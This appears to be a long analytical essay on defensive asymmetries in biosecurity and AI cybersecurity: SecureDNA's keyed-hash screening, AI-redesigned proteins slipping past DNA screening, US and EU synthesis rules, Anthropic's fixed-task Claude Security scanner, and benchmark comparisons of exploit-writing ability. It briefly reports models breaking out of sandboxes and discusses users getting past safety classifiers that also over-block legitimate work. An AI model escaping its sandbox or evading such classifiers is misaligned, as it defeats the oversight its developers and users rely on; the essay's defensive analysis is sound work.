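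3. The keyservers apply the secret key to the disguised window and send it back.
4. The software removes its random number. This leaves a keyed hash, a fingerprint of the window that nobody can compute without the keyservers' help.
5. The software sends the keyed hashes to the database, which compares them with keyed hashes of the listed windows.
6. The database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed and dated record of which version of the list it used.

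An ordinary hash would not be enough because the windows are too short. There are 4^30 possible sequences of 30 letters, or about 1.2 × 10^18. A computer testing a trillion hashes a second could try them all in about two weeks and reveal both the list and the orders. With a keyed hash, each guess has to go through the keyservers, which limit how many windows they process.

Steps 2 to 4 rely on a property of powers. Suppose the software represents a window by a number *h*, chooses a random number *r*, and the secret key is *k*. In the usual form of this technique, the software sends *h*^*r*, and the keyserver raises it to the power *k*. The order of the two powers makes no difference:

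(*h*^*r*)^*k* = (*h*^*k*)^*r*.

The software can therefore undo its own *r* and keep *h*^*k*. All the arithmetic uses remainders, which makes the key hard to work out from the answer when the numbers are large.

As a toy example, take remainders after division by 23, with *h* = 2, *r* = 3 and *k* = 7. The software sends 2^3 = 8. The keyserver raises 8 to the 7th power and returns the remainder, 12. The software then raises 12 to the 4th power. This undoes the earlier cubing, because cubing and then raising to the 4th power is the same as raising to the 12th, and 2^12 leaves the same remainder as 2. The result is 13, the remainder of 2^7. The keyserver receives only the 8, which could have come from a different window and a different random number.

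### Why the key is split among several servers

A single keyserver would be a serious weak point. Anyone who stole its key could hash every possible window, then recover the list and any order whose hashes they had. If the server went offline, every supplier that depended on it would have to stop production or stop screening.

SecureDNA splits the key with a method that Adi Shamir, a co-author of the paper, published in 1979. In the simplest version, two servers must cooperate. The key is the height at which a straight line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, and each server holds one point on that line. Together, the two points determine the line and therefore the key. A thief who steals only one point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any height.

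In the paper's example, the key is split among five servers, and any three are enough to apply it, so the system keeps working if two fail. The servers never put the key together. Each applies its own share, and the combined result is the same as the whole key would have given. The servers also replace their shares regularly, so to steal the key, a thief has to break into three of them between replacements.

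Suppose each server has a 5% chance of a break-in during one of these periods. A single keyserver would then have a 5% chance of losing the key in each period. With five servers and a threshold of three, the chance is about 0.12% if the break-ins are independent. They may not be independent if every server runs the same software with the same flaw, so it helps to have different organizations run the servers.

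| Party | What it holds | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The order | The verdict, and which parts match a public hazard | The rest of the list |
| Each keyserver | One share of the key | How many windows it processes | The order and the list |
| Database | Keyed hashes of the list | The order's length, and which hashes match | The readable order and the readable list |

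The database may also detect that two customers have ordered the same stretch of DNA, although it cannot read it. Scientists who add entries know their own but need not see anyone else's.

These protections also depend on the software around the cryptography, which is where the problem was with Google's forged proof. Sherman and colleagues found a flaw in the login procedure that, under certain conditions, let an attacker get around the query limits that help keep the list secret. A later version of the software fixed it.

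Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using the system. The prototype's servers cost about $8,000 a year and could screen 10 billion letters of DNA a year. At full use, screening a gene of 1,000 letters would cost less than a tenth of a cent, not counting the supplier's own computer.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

Screening against a list works best for sequences that resemble something already on it. SecureDNA includes predicted variants of some hazards, and other tools look for approximate matches. But AI protein-design software can propose a protein that may still function like a known hazard despite having a substantially different sequence.

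In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested how well screening tools handle such proteins. The Microsoft-led team used openly available design software to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. They ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening tools and used other software to estimate which variants were most likely to keep the original protein's function.

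The tools detected the original proteins well but were unreliable on the redesigned ones, and one tool missed more than three-quarters of them. The team then worked with the tools' developers on updates. Afterwards the tools detected, on average, about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work.

This is a large improvement, but if all 10 dangerous orders in the earlier example used such variants, and the software had an independent 97% chance of catching each one, there would still be a 26% chance of missing at least one. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so the 97% figure also depends on software to predict which variants work, and many of them might do nothing. The figure describes design software available at the time of the study, so developers will have to repeat the test as design software improves.

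Before publishing, Wittmann and colleagues told the people who could fix the weakness, much as security researchers do with a software vulnerability. They also left the most sensitive data and code out of the paper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, holds this material and decides who may see it. Applicants must show who they are and why they need it, and the conditions are stricter for more sensitive material.

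Unlike Google's zero-knowledge proof, this arrangement lets some outsiders examine the evidence itself. They can repeat the tests, find mistakes and improve the tools. However, someone has to judge each applicant, and a good researcher without a well-known employer may find it harder to qualify. The arrangement's protection comes from deciding who gets the data, so it is a form of differential access.

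Baum and colleagues expect advances in protein design to gradually undermine screening. They suggest offering design tools through controlled online services and logging hazardous designs, so that screeners know what to look for. These measures would not cover open software like the tools Wittmann and colleagues used, which anyone can run without keeping a log. Some developers instead leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data. This affects what the model can design, but not what a supplier will make.

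### Sellers, machines and queries that escape control

The share of suppliers that screen orders overstates the protection, because a person whose order one supplier refuses can look for another that doesn't screen. If 80% of suppliers screen, a customer who picks one at random has an 80% chance of being screened, but the chance is lower for a customer who is trying to avoid screening.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), published by the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio, sets goals for 2030 that partly address this. The goals are for more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. Another goal is for enough uncertainty to remain that a "bad actor can't easily identify which providers might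 let an order through". That requires another kind of secrecy, which may be harder to maintain than the secrecy of the list, because honest customers and regulators want to know which suppliers screen.

Benchtop synthesizers let users make DNA without an outside supplier. The manufacturer can build screening into a new machine, and Baum and colleagues showed that a $50 computer can run SecureDNA's client software. Older machines are harder to deal with because their owners may have no reason to replace them.

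Repeated queries could expose the list, because each answer reveals a little about it and the answers add up. SecureDNA limits queries, which makes a blind search impractical. At three trillion windows a year, a rate the paper considers enough for the whole world's orders, testing all 4^30 possibilities would take nearly 400,000 years. The limits are less effective against someone who has a particular sequence in mind, since one answer may be enough. SecureDNA also records patterns of matches for each registered supplier and machine so that its staff can notice unusual activity.

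### Screening rules in late 2026

The United States has moved from asking suppliers to screen DNA orders toward checking that they do. In April 2024, the White House made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace those rules. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late.

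Under the new policy, researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must send every order of 50 or more letters to a screener that NIST has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the nonprofit security organization NTI, adds that NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and run its own tests of screeners and suppliers. The earlier rules relied mainly on suppliers' own statements, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

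New benchtop machines will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

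The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that a future administration could revise it. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one law that covers every supplier. An open letter reproduced by HEAL Security also calls for mandatory screening, with support from both the heads of major AI companies and AI skeptics.

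*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in Science, reports that several biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but pointed out weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, a co-author of the SecureDNA paper, is concerned that the policy leaves pieces shorter than 50 letters unscreened. SecureDNA's minimum is 30. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old ones. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts whether NIST will have enough money for all the work the policy gives it.

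The US health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Buyers need this list to follow the rules, but it somewhat undermines the uncertainty that Monrad and colleagues want to preserve. A supplier may be left off the list only because it has not applied, but its absence, like a missing safety proof, will become more informative as the list grows.

In October 2024, the British government published guidance asking suppliers to screen orders and customers voluntarily. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses Britain's efforts alongside those of the European Union and New Zealand. The paper argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to American customers.

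A broader European Union proposal would make screening mandatory. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) argues that differing or missing national rules raise companies' costs and weaken prevention. Sellers would have to verify who their customers are and why they need the products, according to IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026). White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* adds that the duties would extend to benchtop equipment and that an advisory group would watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in biology. As an EU regulation, the act would apply directly in every member state, whoever funds the customer. In June 2026, health ministers were still divided over the act, though on a matter unrelated to screening, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026).

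### How much of the advantage comes from the design

If everyone had SecureDNA's software and access to its servers, suppliers could use them to avoid making dangerous DNA by mistake, but someone who wanted to make dangerous DNA on their own machine could leave the software off. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that no software can prevent this unless the machine's hardware requires its use. Encryption, by contrast, keeps out attackers who never agreed to use it.

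Most of the defensive advantage therefore comes from control over supply, because the supplier can withhold something the customer needs. Consortium members used this control for years before SecureDNA existed, with less private methods and more manual review. SecureDNA would protect nobody without cooperating suppliers or locked machines. The exemption tokens also depend on this control, since they let one laboratory buy a sequence that the system denies to another.

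The design adds a smaller advantage of its own. If every supplier received a readable list, an attacker would need only one copy to study it. SecureDNA lets suppliers screen their orders, while an attacker using the same interface learns little about the list beyond the sequences they submit. The supply point is the same in both cases and only the design differs, so this advantage passes the equal-access test. It is largest for hazards that are not yet public and small for those that anyone can look up.

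Privacy and low cost also make it easier to extend screening to more of the market. Customers have less reason to avoid a supplier that screens if the screening service can't read their designs. Baum and colleagues argue that free screening could persuade governments to regulate, because regulation would no longer put their own companies at a disadvantage. But governments might not respond this way. The American policy took many months longer than planned even though workable tools already existed.

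Controlling synthetic DNA helps only as long as attackers need to buy it or a machine that makes it. Gronvall points out that people can modify DNA in many ways without building it from scratch, and she considers screening necessary but only one of many measures. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic and do not depend on catching a dangerous order.

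## Limiting a strong model to fixed defensive tasks

DNA suppliers can refuse an order because the customer needs them to make the molecule. An AI developer that runs its strongest model only on its own servers has similar control, and can offer a few fixed tasks instead of open access to the model. The user submits a specified type of input, such as a program's source code, to a procedure the developer has written. The procedure returns a specified type of result, such as a list of vulnerabilities with suggested patches, and the user never prompts the model directly. This result is much more useful to the program's owner than a verdict alone, but also to an attacker who obtains it.

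Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access to the model is the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can try to steer it toward harmful work. The risk is much lower if users can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert. In August 2026 Anthropic applied this idea to Claude Security, a service that scans software for vulnerabilities. The company also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way.

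The design avoids part of the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which a model can't tell what a user intends. The developer writes the instructions, so the developer doesn't have to guess the purpose of a conversation, but still has to know whose software the user has submitted.

### From repository to patch

Claude Security is in beta for companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. It works on repositories, the stores where programmers keep a program's source code and the history of its changes. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the service's help page, describes most of the process:

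1. **Connection.** The company gives the service access to its code. One project can include up to eight repositories.
2. **Context.** Claude reads the code and writes a threat model, which covers how the company runs the software, who can reach it and which risks the company accepts. The company's staff can correct this and add documents.
3. **Scan.** A Mythos model follows data through the code and looks for vulnerabilities. The first scan can take several hours, and later scans follow as the code changes.
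4. **Validation.** Claude re-examines each result, tries to prove or disprove it, and filters out false alarms, according to Anthropic.
5. **Finding.** The user receives a report on each remaining vulnerability.
6. **Patch.** The user can open the finding in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write a patch. This step uses whichever models the company already has access to, and a person must approve the patch.

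Each finding includes the flaw's location, its category in the Common Weakness Enumeration (a public catalog), severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. Severity depends on the setting. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read and change data without logging in is critical, but the same kind of flaw may be rated medium if an attacker needs a login and can see only a few harmless details.

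Validation matters because false alarms take up a lot of defenders' time. Nikos Baxevanis, a security engineer at the Ethereum Foundation, took part in an AI-assisted scan of Ethereum's software in July. He was surprised that finding bugs took so little of the work compared with separating real bugs from convincing false alarms (Mboizi, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*). Claude Security automates some of that work, but Claude is checking its own results, so it could misunderstand the code in the same way both times.

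A scan that finds nothing is also weaker evidence of safety than a formal proof. Two scans of the same code can return different results because the model adapts its analysis each time. Several clean scans can reasonably make an owner more confident, but they don't prove that every input is safe.

Anthropic keeps users from accessing the strong model directly. Each project's chat window runs on a model that the customer is already allowed to use. Companies can also run a plugin in their own environment, but Anthropic's *Claude Security* explains that Mythos scans are available only in the hosted service.

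Users still have some influence over the strong model because it reads their code, documents and corrections to the threat model. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to verify that the model stays within its task. The August announcement gives no test results for these measures, so outsiders can't judge how well they work.

### Who owns the code

The terms of use allow customers to scan only code that they or their company own and have the right to scan. They exclude open-source projects outside the company's own codebase. The technical checks are less strict than the terms. For code hosted on GitHub, an owner installs Anthropic's app and chooses which repositories it can read. For other hosts, the user enters the repository's address and an access token, which works like a password.

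According to the October version of Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, each user's GitHub account also had to belong to the organization that had installed the app. The newer version doesn't mention this check, although the service may still run it.

These steps show that a customer can read the code, but not that they own it. For ownership, Anthropic relies on its contract with the customer, a paying business that it can identify and hold to the terms. The contract should discourage many kinds of misuse, but it isn't a property of the scanner. Anthropic's OSS Scanner is stricter because a project's core maintainers have to enroll it.

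The ownership rule matters because the findings contain more than the August announcement might suggest. The help page lists a field called "How the attack works", which explains how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw. Another field gives the conditions the attack requires and the damage it could do, and a finding may include a diagram of the attack path. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning* adds that the service explains how to reproduce a flaw. Users can't ask Mythos for a working exploit, but they do receive much of the information needed to start writing one.

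### A stronger model behind the same interface

In November 2026 Anthropic moved Claude Security to a newer model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products in its title are the same underlying model. Fable has safety classifiers, separate models that watch requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. Anthropic therefore offers one model in three ways:

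| Product | Who can use it | What they can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Everyone | Anything the safety classifiers don't block |
| Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security | Enterprise customers | A scan of their own code |
| Mythos 5.2 directly | Vetted users | Anything their level of access allows |

Fable's classifiers have to screen requests on any subject, and they sometimes block legitimate work. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Claude Security largely avoids these mistaken blocks because its users can't make open-ended requests to the strong model.

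The upgrade made the scanner considerably better. In a test on 1,829 already public vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 78.3% for the earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Finding unknown flaws is a different task from rediscovering published ones, but Mozilla's experience also suggests an improvement. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the earlier model's results in scans of the Firefox browser, even though previous rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

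Enterprise customers still need no vetting and still receive only findings. But the findings now come from a more capable model, so a scan of someone else's code would be more useful to an attacker. The risk therefore increases even though the output format stays the same. The ownership checks have to prevent more harm than they did in August, but they appear to be no stricter.

### Source code and compiled programs

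Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released for general use in July 2026, has looser restrictions. Users talk to the model directly, and safety classifiers block certain tasks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but not in compiled programs, which are code translated into instructions a computer can run.

A small detector reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a larger classifier, which helps decide whether to block them. These safeguards also block requests for exploit writing and penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that blocked requests in Anthropic's own apps go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 is also weaker than Mythos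 5 at writing exploits, which offers some protection if a user gets past the classifiers.

Anthropic argues that looking for bugs in source code is a core part of writing secure software, while searching compiled programs for them is more often an offensive technique. Most companies that sell software keep the source code private and ship only the compiled version, so an outsider who wants to attack the program has to work from that. The rule therefore helps the company find its own flaws faster but gives the outsider little new help.

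This passes the equal-access test because both sides have the same model under the same rule. The company gains more because it has the source code and the attacker doesn't. Source code is a little like a secret key in encryption, but it is a much weaker secret because many employees and contractors need to read it. Someone who steals the code can also use the model to search it.

For open-source software, this advantage disappears because anyone can read the code. An attacker can submit the same files as the maintainer and get the same list of flaws. Whether the maintainer benefits more then depends on how quickly they can write a patch and get users to install it.

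| Software | Who can read the source code | Who benefits from source-code scans |
|---|---|---|
| A company's private software | The company | The company |
| A published open-source library | Everyone | Both sides |
| Open-source code before publication | Its author | The author |
| A supplier's program used in a hospital | The supplier | The supplier, and the hospital if the supplier issues a patch |

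The third row supports part of Anthropic's reasoning. A programmer who checks new code before publishing it can remove a flaw before any attacker can see it. This advantage may last only minutes for projects that develop in public, but it would apply to every future change. Checking new code does not fix flaws in the huge amount of open-source code that people have already published and installed.

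The rule also hinders some defenders. A hospital may depend on a device whose manufacturer has closed, and its security staff may have only the compiled program. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries also required working with compiled code. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to look for flaws in compiled programs, and it offers exemptions for vetted users. These defenders therefore depend on access rules for help that the general model won't give them.

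### Other systems that find and fix flaws

OpenAI's Codex Security is similar to Claude Security. *Codex Security setup* describes how a customer connects a GitHub repository and receives reviewed findings, along with pull requests (proposed code changes) to fix them. Since the customer chooses the repository, this design also depends on whether the customer is entitled to scan it.

Google has avoided this question in some of its work by choosing the targets itself. Its Big Sleep system looks for vulnerabilities, and CodeMender, which Google announced in October 2025, writes patches. In the six months before the announcement, Google sent 72 security fixes to open-source projects after its researchers had reviewed each one. Choosing the targets kept attackers from submitting programs to the system, but it also excluded maintainers whose projects Google hadn't chosen.

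DARPA tested whether AI systems could find and patch software flaws without human help. In the final round of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, systems built by seven teams searched 54 million lines of code that contained planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). They also found 18 flaws that the organizers hadn't planted.

These percentages combine the results of all seven teams, so a user of any one system should expect less. The results are more than a year old, and models have become much better since. The gap between the two percentages comes from 11 planted flaws that the systems found but none managed to patch. In real software, the owner would have learned of those flaws without getting a fix, while an attacker with the same output would have had flaws to try to exploit.

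DARPA arranged for the teams to release their systems as open-source software, so that any maintainer could use them. But the released systems no longer restrict anyone to a defensive task, because anyone who runs one on their own computer can choose the target and ignore the patches. The benefits may still be greater than the risks, particularly for projects that can't afford a commercial service.

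Anthropic tries to keep the restriction when other companies build on its models. Its *Cyber Verification Program* distinguishes several kinds of offering. In a managed service, a security firm's staff use the model, review the results and give the customer only the finished work. In a constrained product, customers use a tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for constrained products in early October. It now accepts these products for defensive work if it can keep the data, but it still doesn't accept products that let customers prompt the model.

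A managed service puts a person between the model and the customer, and that person may notice an odd request, but the service is slower and more expensive. A constrained product can serve far more defenders, but its safety depends on how well the firm has built it and how carefully it checks who its customers are.

### How useful a finding is to an attacker

The contents of a report affect which side gains more from it. Suppose an owner needs 40 hours to find a flaw, 20 to write a patch, and 40 to test and install it. An attacker needs 40 hours to find the same flaw and 60 to write an exploit, so each side starts with 100 hours of work. An AI report then cuts the time to find the flaw to 4 hours for whoever reads it. Including a suggested fix cuts the patch-writing time to 5 hours, and including an explanation of the attack cuts the exploit-writing time to 30.

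| What both sides receive | Owner's hours | Attacker's hours | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | None |
| The flaw's location | 64 | 64 | None |
| The location and a fix | 49 | 64 | 1.3 times better for the owner |
| The location, a fix and an explanation of the attack | 49 | 34 | 1.4 times better for the attacker |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a fixed task's output matters. Including a fix in the report gives the owner an advantage even if the attacker has the same report. Including an explanation of the attack can shift the advantage to the attacker. The explanation also helps the owner decide whether a finding is real, but in this example it would have to save the owner 15 hours just to cancel the attacker's advantage.

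Claude Security's findings contain everything in the last row. The service favors defenders if only the owner receives the findings, but could favor attackers if they received them too. A company therefore has to guard its list of unpatched flaws. The service can send new findings to other tools, such as a chat program or a task tracker, and someone could steal the copies stored there. Depending on their permissions, some staff may also be able to see findings for repositories they can't open on GitHub.

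Returning only the patch would not solve this, because a skilled reader can usually work out the flaw from the changes to the code. The danger remains until the owner installs the patch, which often takes a while. As of November 2, 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported to open-source projects.

Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of organizations early access to Mythos, also suggests that finding flaws isn't enough. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. A find-and-fix service helps write the patch, but the owner is still largely responsible for testing and installing it.

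A more general limit of checking what a system returns is that answers that are harmless separately can add up to a harmful whole. Fixed tasks reduce this problem because users can't freely choose their next question. The developer can also review a customer's requests together. By default, Anthropic keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, which makes such a review possible. Customers with very sensitive code may not want Anthropic to keep it for that long.

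### Legitimate uses that defenders lose

A model restricted to findings and fixes can't do some of the work defenders need. The most important example is probably proving that a flaw matters. A security team may have hundreds of findings and too few programmers to fix them all. A manager or supplier who doubts a written explanation may take a flaw more seriously after seeing someone exploit it in a safe test. Anthropic's program for vetted users exists partly because its general models may block attempts to validate an exploit or run an authorized penetration test.

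Claude Security's explanations partly fill this gap by letting a programmer follow the reasoning and often reproduce the problem, but they are still based mainly on reading the code. According to the help page, Claude can miss facts about how a company runs its software. For example, a flaw that looks serious in the code may be harmless because a firewall blocks every route to it. A penetration test on the running system could show whether an attacker can reach the flaw, and could also reveal configuration mistakes that don't appear in the code.

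Stronger evidence that a vulnerability is real helps owners set priorities and convince others, but the most convincing evidence is a working exploit, which is also what an attacker wants most. A service could run the exploit privately in an isolated copy of the software and report only that it succeeded. This would give the owner better evidence than a written explanation without giving an attacker working code. However, the owner would still have to trust the service's report, and building a realistic copy of every customer's system would add to the cost.

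The ownership rule also excludes hospitals that rely on a supplier's software, as well as independent researchers. Both might find flaws the owner has overlooked or has little interest in fixing. They can apply for vetted access or use a general model on source code they can read, but only owners can use the strongest scanner. This drawback is acceptable if owners act on what the scanner finds. When they don't, the people who depend on the software may know less about its flaws than a determined attacker does.

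## Training a model to be weaker at attack than at defense

Users of Claude Security can't ask its model for an exploit, but the model can write one. A developer could instead try to train a model that is good at finding and fixing vulnerabilities but bad at exploiting them. Anyone could then use it directly, including the hospitals and independent researchers that a fixed scanning service excludes. Anthropic came close to this in July 2026 with Claude Opus 5, which nearly matched the company's strongest model at finding flaws but was clearly worse at exploiting them. The next Opus model closed the gap about two months later. Researchers have had more success in biology, where they can keep some dangerous knowledge from a model by leaving it out of the training data.

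### How a developer can weaken a skill

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The developer then gives it tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Programming suits this training because a computer can check many of the answers.

The simplest way to make a model weaker at attack is to leave out training tasks that involve writing exploits and otherwise train it as usual. This takes almost no extra effort and doesn't harm other skills, but the model may still learn to write exploits from its training text or from related tasks.

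Reducing a skill during training takes more work. The developer collects examples of what the model should do badly, such as writing exploits, and of what it should still do well, such as writing patches. Training then tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

*L*_keep − *λ* × *L*_remove.

Here *L*_keep is the model's average error on the wanted skills, *L*_remove is its average error on the unwanted ones, and *λ* sets how strongly training suppresses the unwanted skills. The quantity is small when the model makes few mistakes on patches and many on exploits. Developers usually cap *L*_remove, because otherwise training could keep lowering the quantity by making the model worse at the unwanted task at the expense of everything else. If the two skills rely mostly on the same abilities, a large *λ* damages both.

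A developer can also remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. One way is to filter out documents on the subject before pretraining. Another is to steer what the model learns about the subject into a separate part of its network and delete that part afterwards.

All of these methods aim to change what a model can do, whereas a model trained to refuse a request may still have the skill to fulfill it. Training can also change what a model tends to do on its own. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 got better at discovering vulnerabilities while becoming less inclined to break out of sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers run it. Being less inclined to escape makes the model safer to leave unsupervised, but it doesn't make the model's skill any less useful to someone who wants an exploit.

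### Testing Opus 5 against Mythos 5

Anthropic tried to reduce cyber skills more than other skills when it trained Claude Opus 4.7, a model from earlier in 2026. It is hard to tell how well this worked. Anthropic ranked Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, far below Mythos 5 at cyber tasks, but a less capable model would probably have ranked lower anyway. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare Opus 4.7's scores with those of a copy trained the same way but without the reduction.

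With Opus 5, Anthropic took the simpler approach of not deliberately training the model on cybersecurity tasks, and it attributes the model's cyber skills to general improvements. Opus 5 is also a better subject for comparison because its general ability is close to that of Mythos 5. Anthropic later put Opus 5 at 160.7 and Mythos 5 at 159.5 on an index that combines many benchmark results, a difference well within the margin of error. So if Opus 5 is much worse at writing exploits, lower general ability is not an obvious explanation.

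Anthropic ran its cyber tests with the safeguards off, so the scores measure what each model can do rather than what the company allows. Three of the tests give the clearest comparison.

The OSS-Fuzz test uses about 830 entry points from 228 open-source projects. The model receives an entry point but no hint about where a flaw might be. It has to find one and exploit it as far as it can. It scores 0.2 for a crash caused by a memory error and 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next, with three grades in between. Any score above zero means the model found a flaw.

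In the Firefox test, the model starts with 50 categories of crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in version 147 of the browser. Mozilla fixed these flaws in version 148. The model has to pick a promising crash and turn it into an exploit that copies a secret file. It gets five trials for each category, or 250 in all. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and some other defenses, so a successful exploit would not be enough to break into an ordinary user's computer.

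ExploitBench, which outside researchers designed, covers 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it. Automatic checks award up to 16 points for progress toward a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code. Each model makes ten attempts at each vulnerability, for a total of 410 runs. In half of them, the testing software prompts the model to continue if it stops early.

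| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz targets on which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| Complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Full Firefox exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Full ExploitBench exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |

Opus 5 found flaws on only about five fewer OSS-Fuzz targets than Mythos 5, but it produced fewer than a third as many complete exploits. It also trailed by 41% on the Firefox test and 25% on ExploitBench.

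Another test, CyScenarioBench from the security company Irregular, measures whether a model can plan and carry out a simulated attack with many dependent steps. Opus 5 solved 33.7% of the challenges and Mythos 5 solved 47.0%. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 known vulnerabilities, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each model had two hours.

### How much the gap would protect defenders

The evidence that Opus 5 is as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws comes almost entirely from OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic draws the same conclusion from the Firefox test, in which Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of trials and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. But the model receives the crashes at the start of that test, so the test measures how well it chooses among known flaws and exploits them, not how well it finds them.

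OSS-Fuzz may also have become too easy to show which of the best models is better at finding flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, a later model that is much better at writing exploits, found flaws on 78.7% of the targets, slightly fewer than either of the others. All three models score about 80% despite their very different exploit skills, so the remaining targets may be very hard. Mythos 5 could then be better than Opus 5 at finding flaws without the test showing it.

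The difference in complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz is based on small numbers. If the two models were equally likely to produce each of the 17 exploits, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would happen about 5% of the time. The Firefox result is much stronger evidence because it comes from many more successes.

Even a large difference in success rates may not slow an attacker much, since an attacker can try again and see at once whether an exploit works. Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of the Firefox trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. If tries were independent, an attacker would need 1.9 on average with Opus 5 and 1.1 with Mythos 5. They aren't fully independent, because some crashes are harder to exploit than others, and a model may never succeed on the hardest. But a model that fails half the time on the easier ones is still very useful to an attacker.

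The price difference narrows the gap further. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. If each attempt used the same amount of text, Opus 5 would cost slightly less per successful exploit.

In the earlier invented example, a report with a suggested fix left the owner with 49 hours of work and the attacker with 64, including 60 to write the exploit. If the model also cut those 60 hours to 45, the owner would lose the advantage. The owner stays ahead only if the model saves the attacker less than a quarter of the exploit-writing time. No published test of Opus 5 measures hours saved, but a model that writes working exploits in half of its attempts probably saves more than a quarter.

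### Whether the training choice caused the gap

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents Opus 5's relative weakness at attack as deliberate, because it avoided training the model directly on offensive tasks. Mowshowitz also thinks this choice partly explains the weakness. This is plausible, but there are good reasons to doubt that the choice made much difference.

Opus 4.8 produced 2 full exploits on ExploitBench. Opus 5, released eight weeks later without deliberate cyber training, produced 99, about three-quarters of the way from Opus 4.8's score to Mythos 5's. If Anthropic had also tried to reduce Opus 4.8's cyber skills, dropping that effort could explain some of the jump, but its size suggests that general progress caused most of it.

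Results from Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, support this explanation. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 wasn't optimized for cyber tasks either, and its cyber skills probably come from its general abilities. Although Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 followed much the same policy on cyber training, Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits on ExploitBench, while Opus 5 produced them in about a quarter of its runs.

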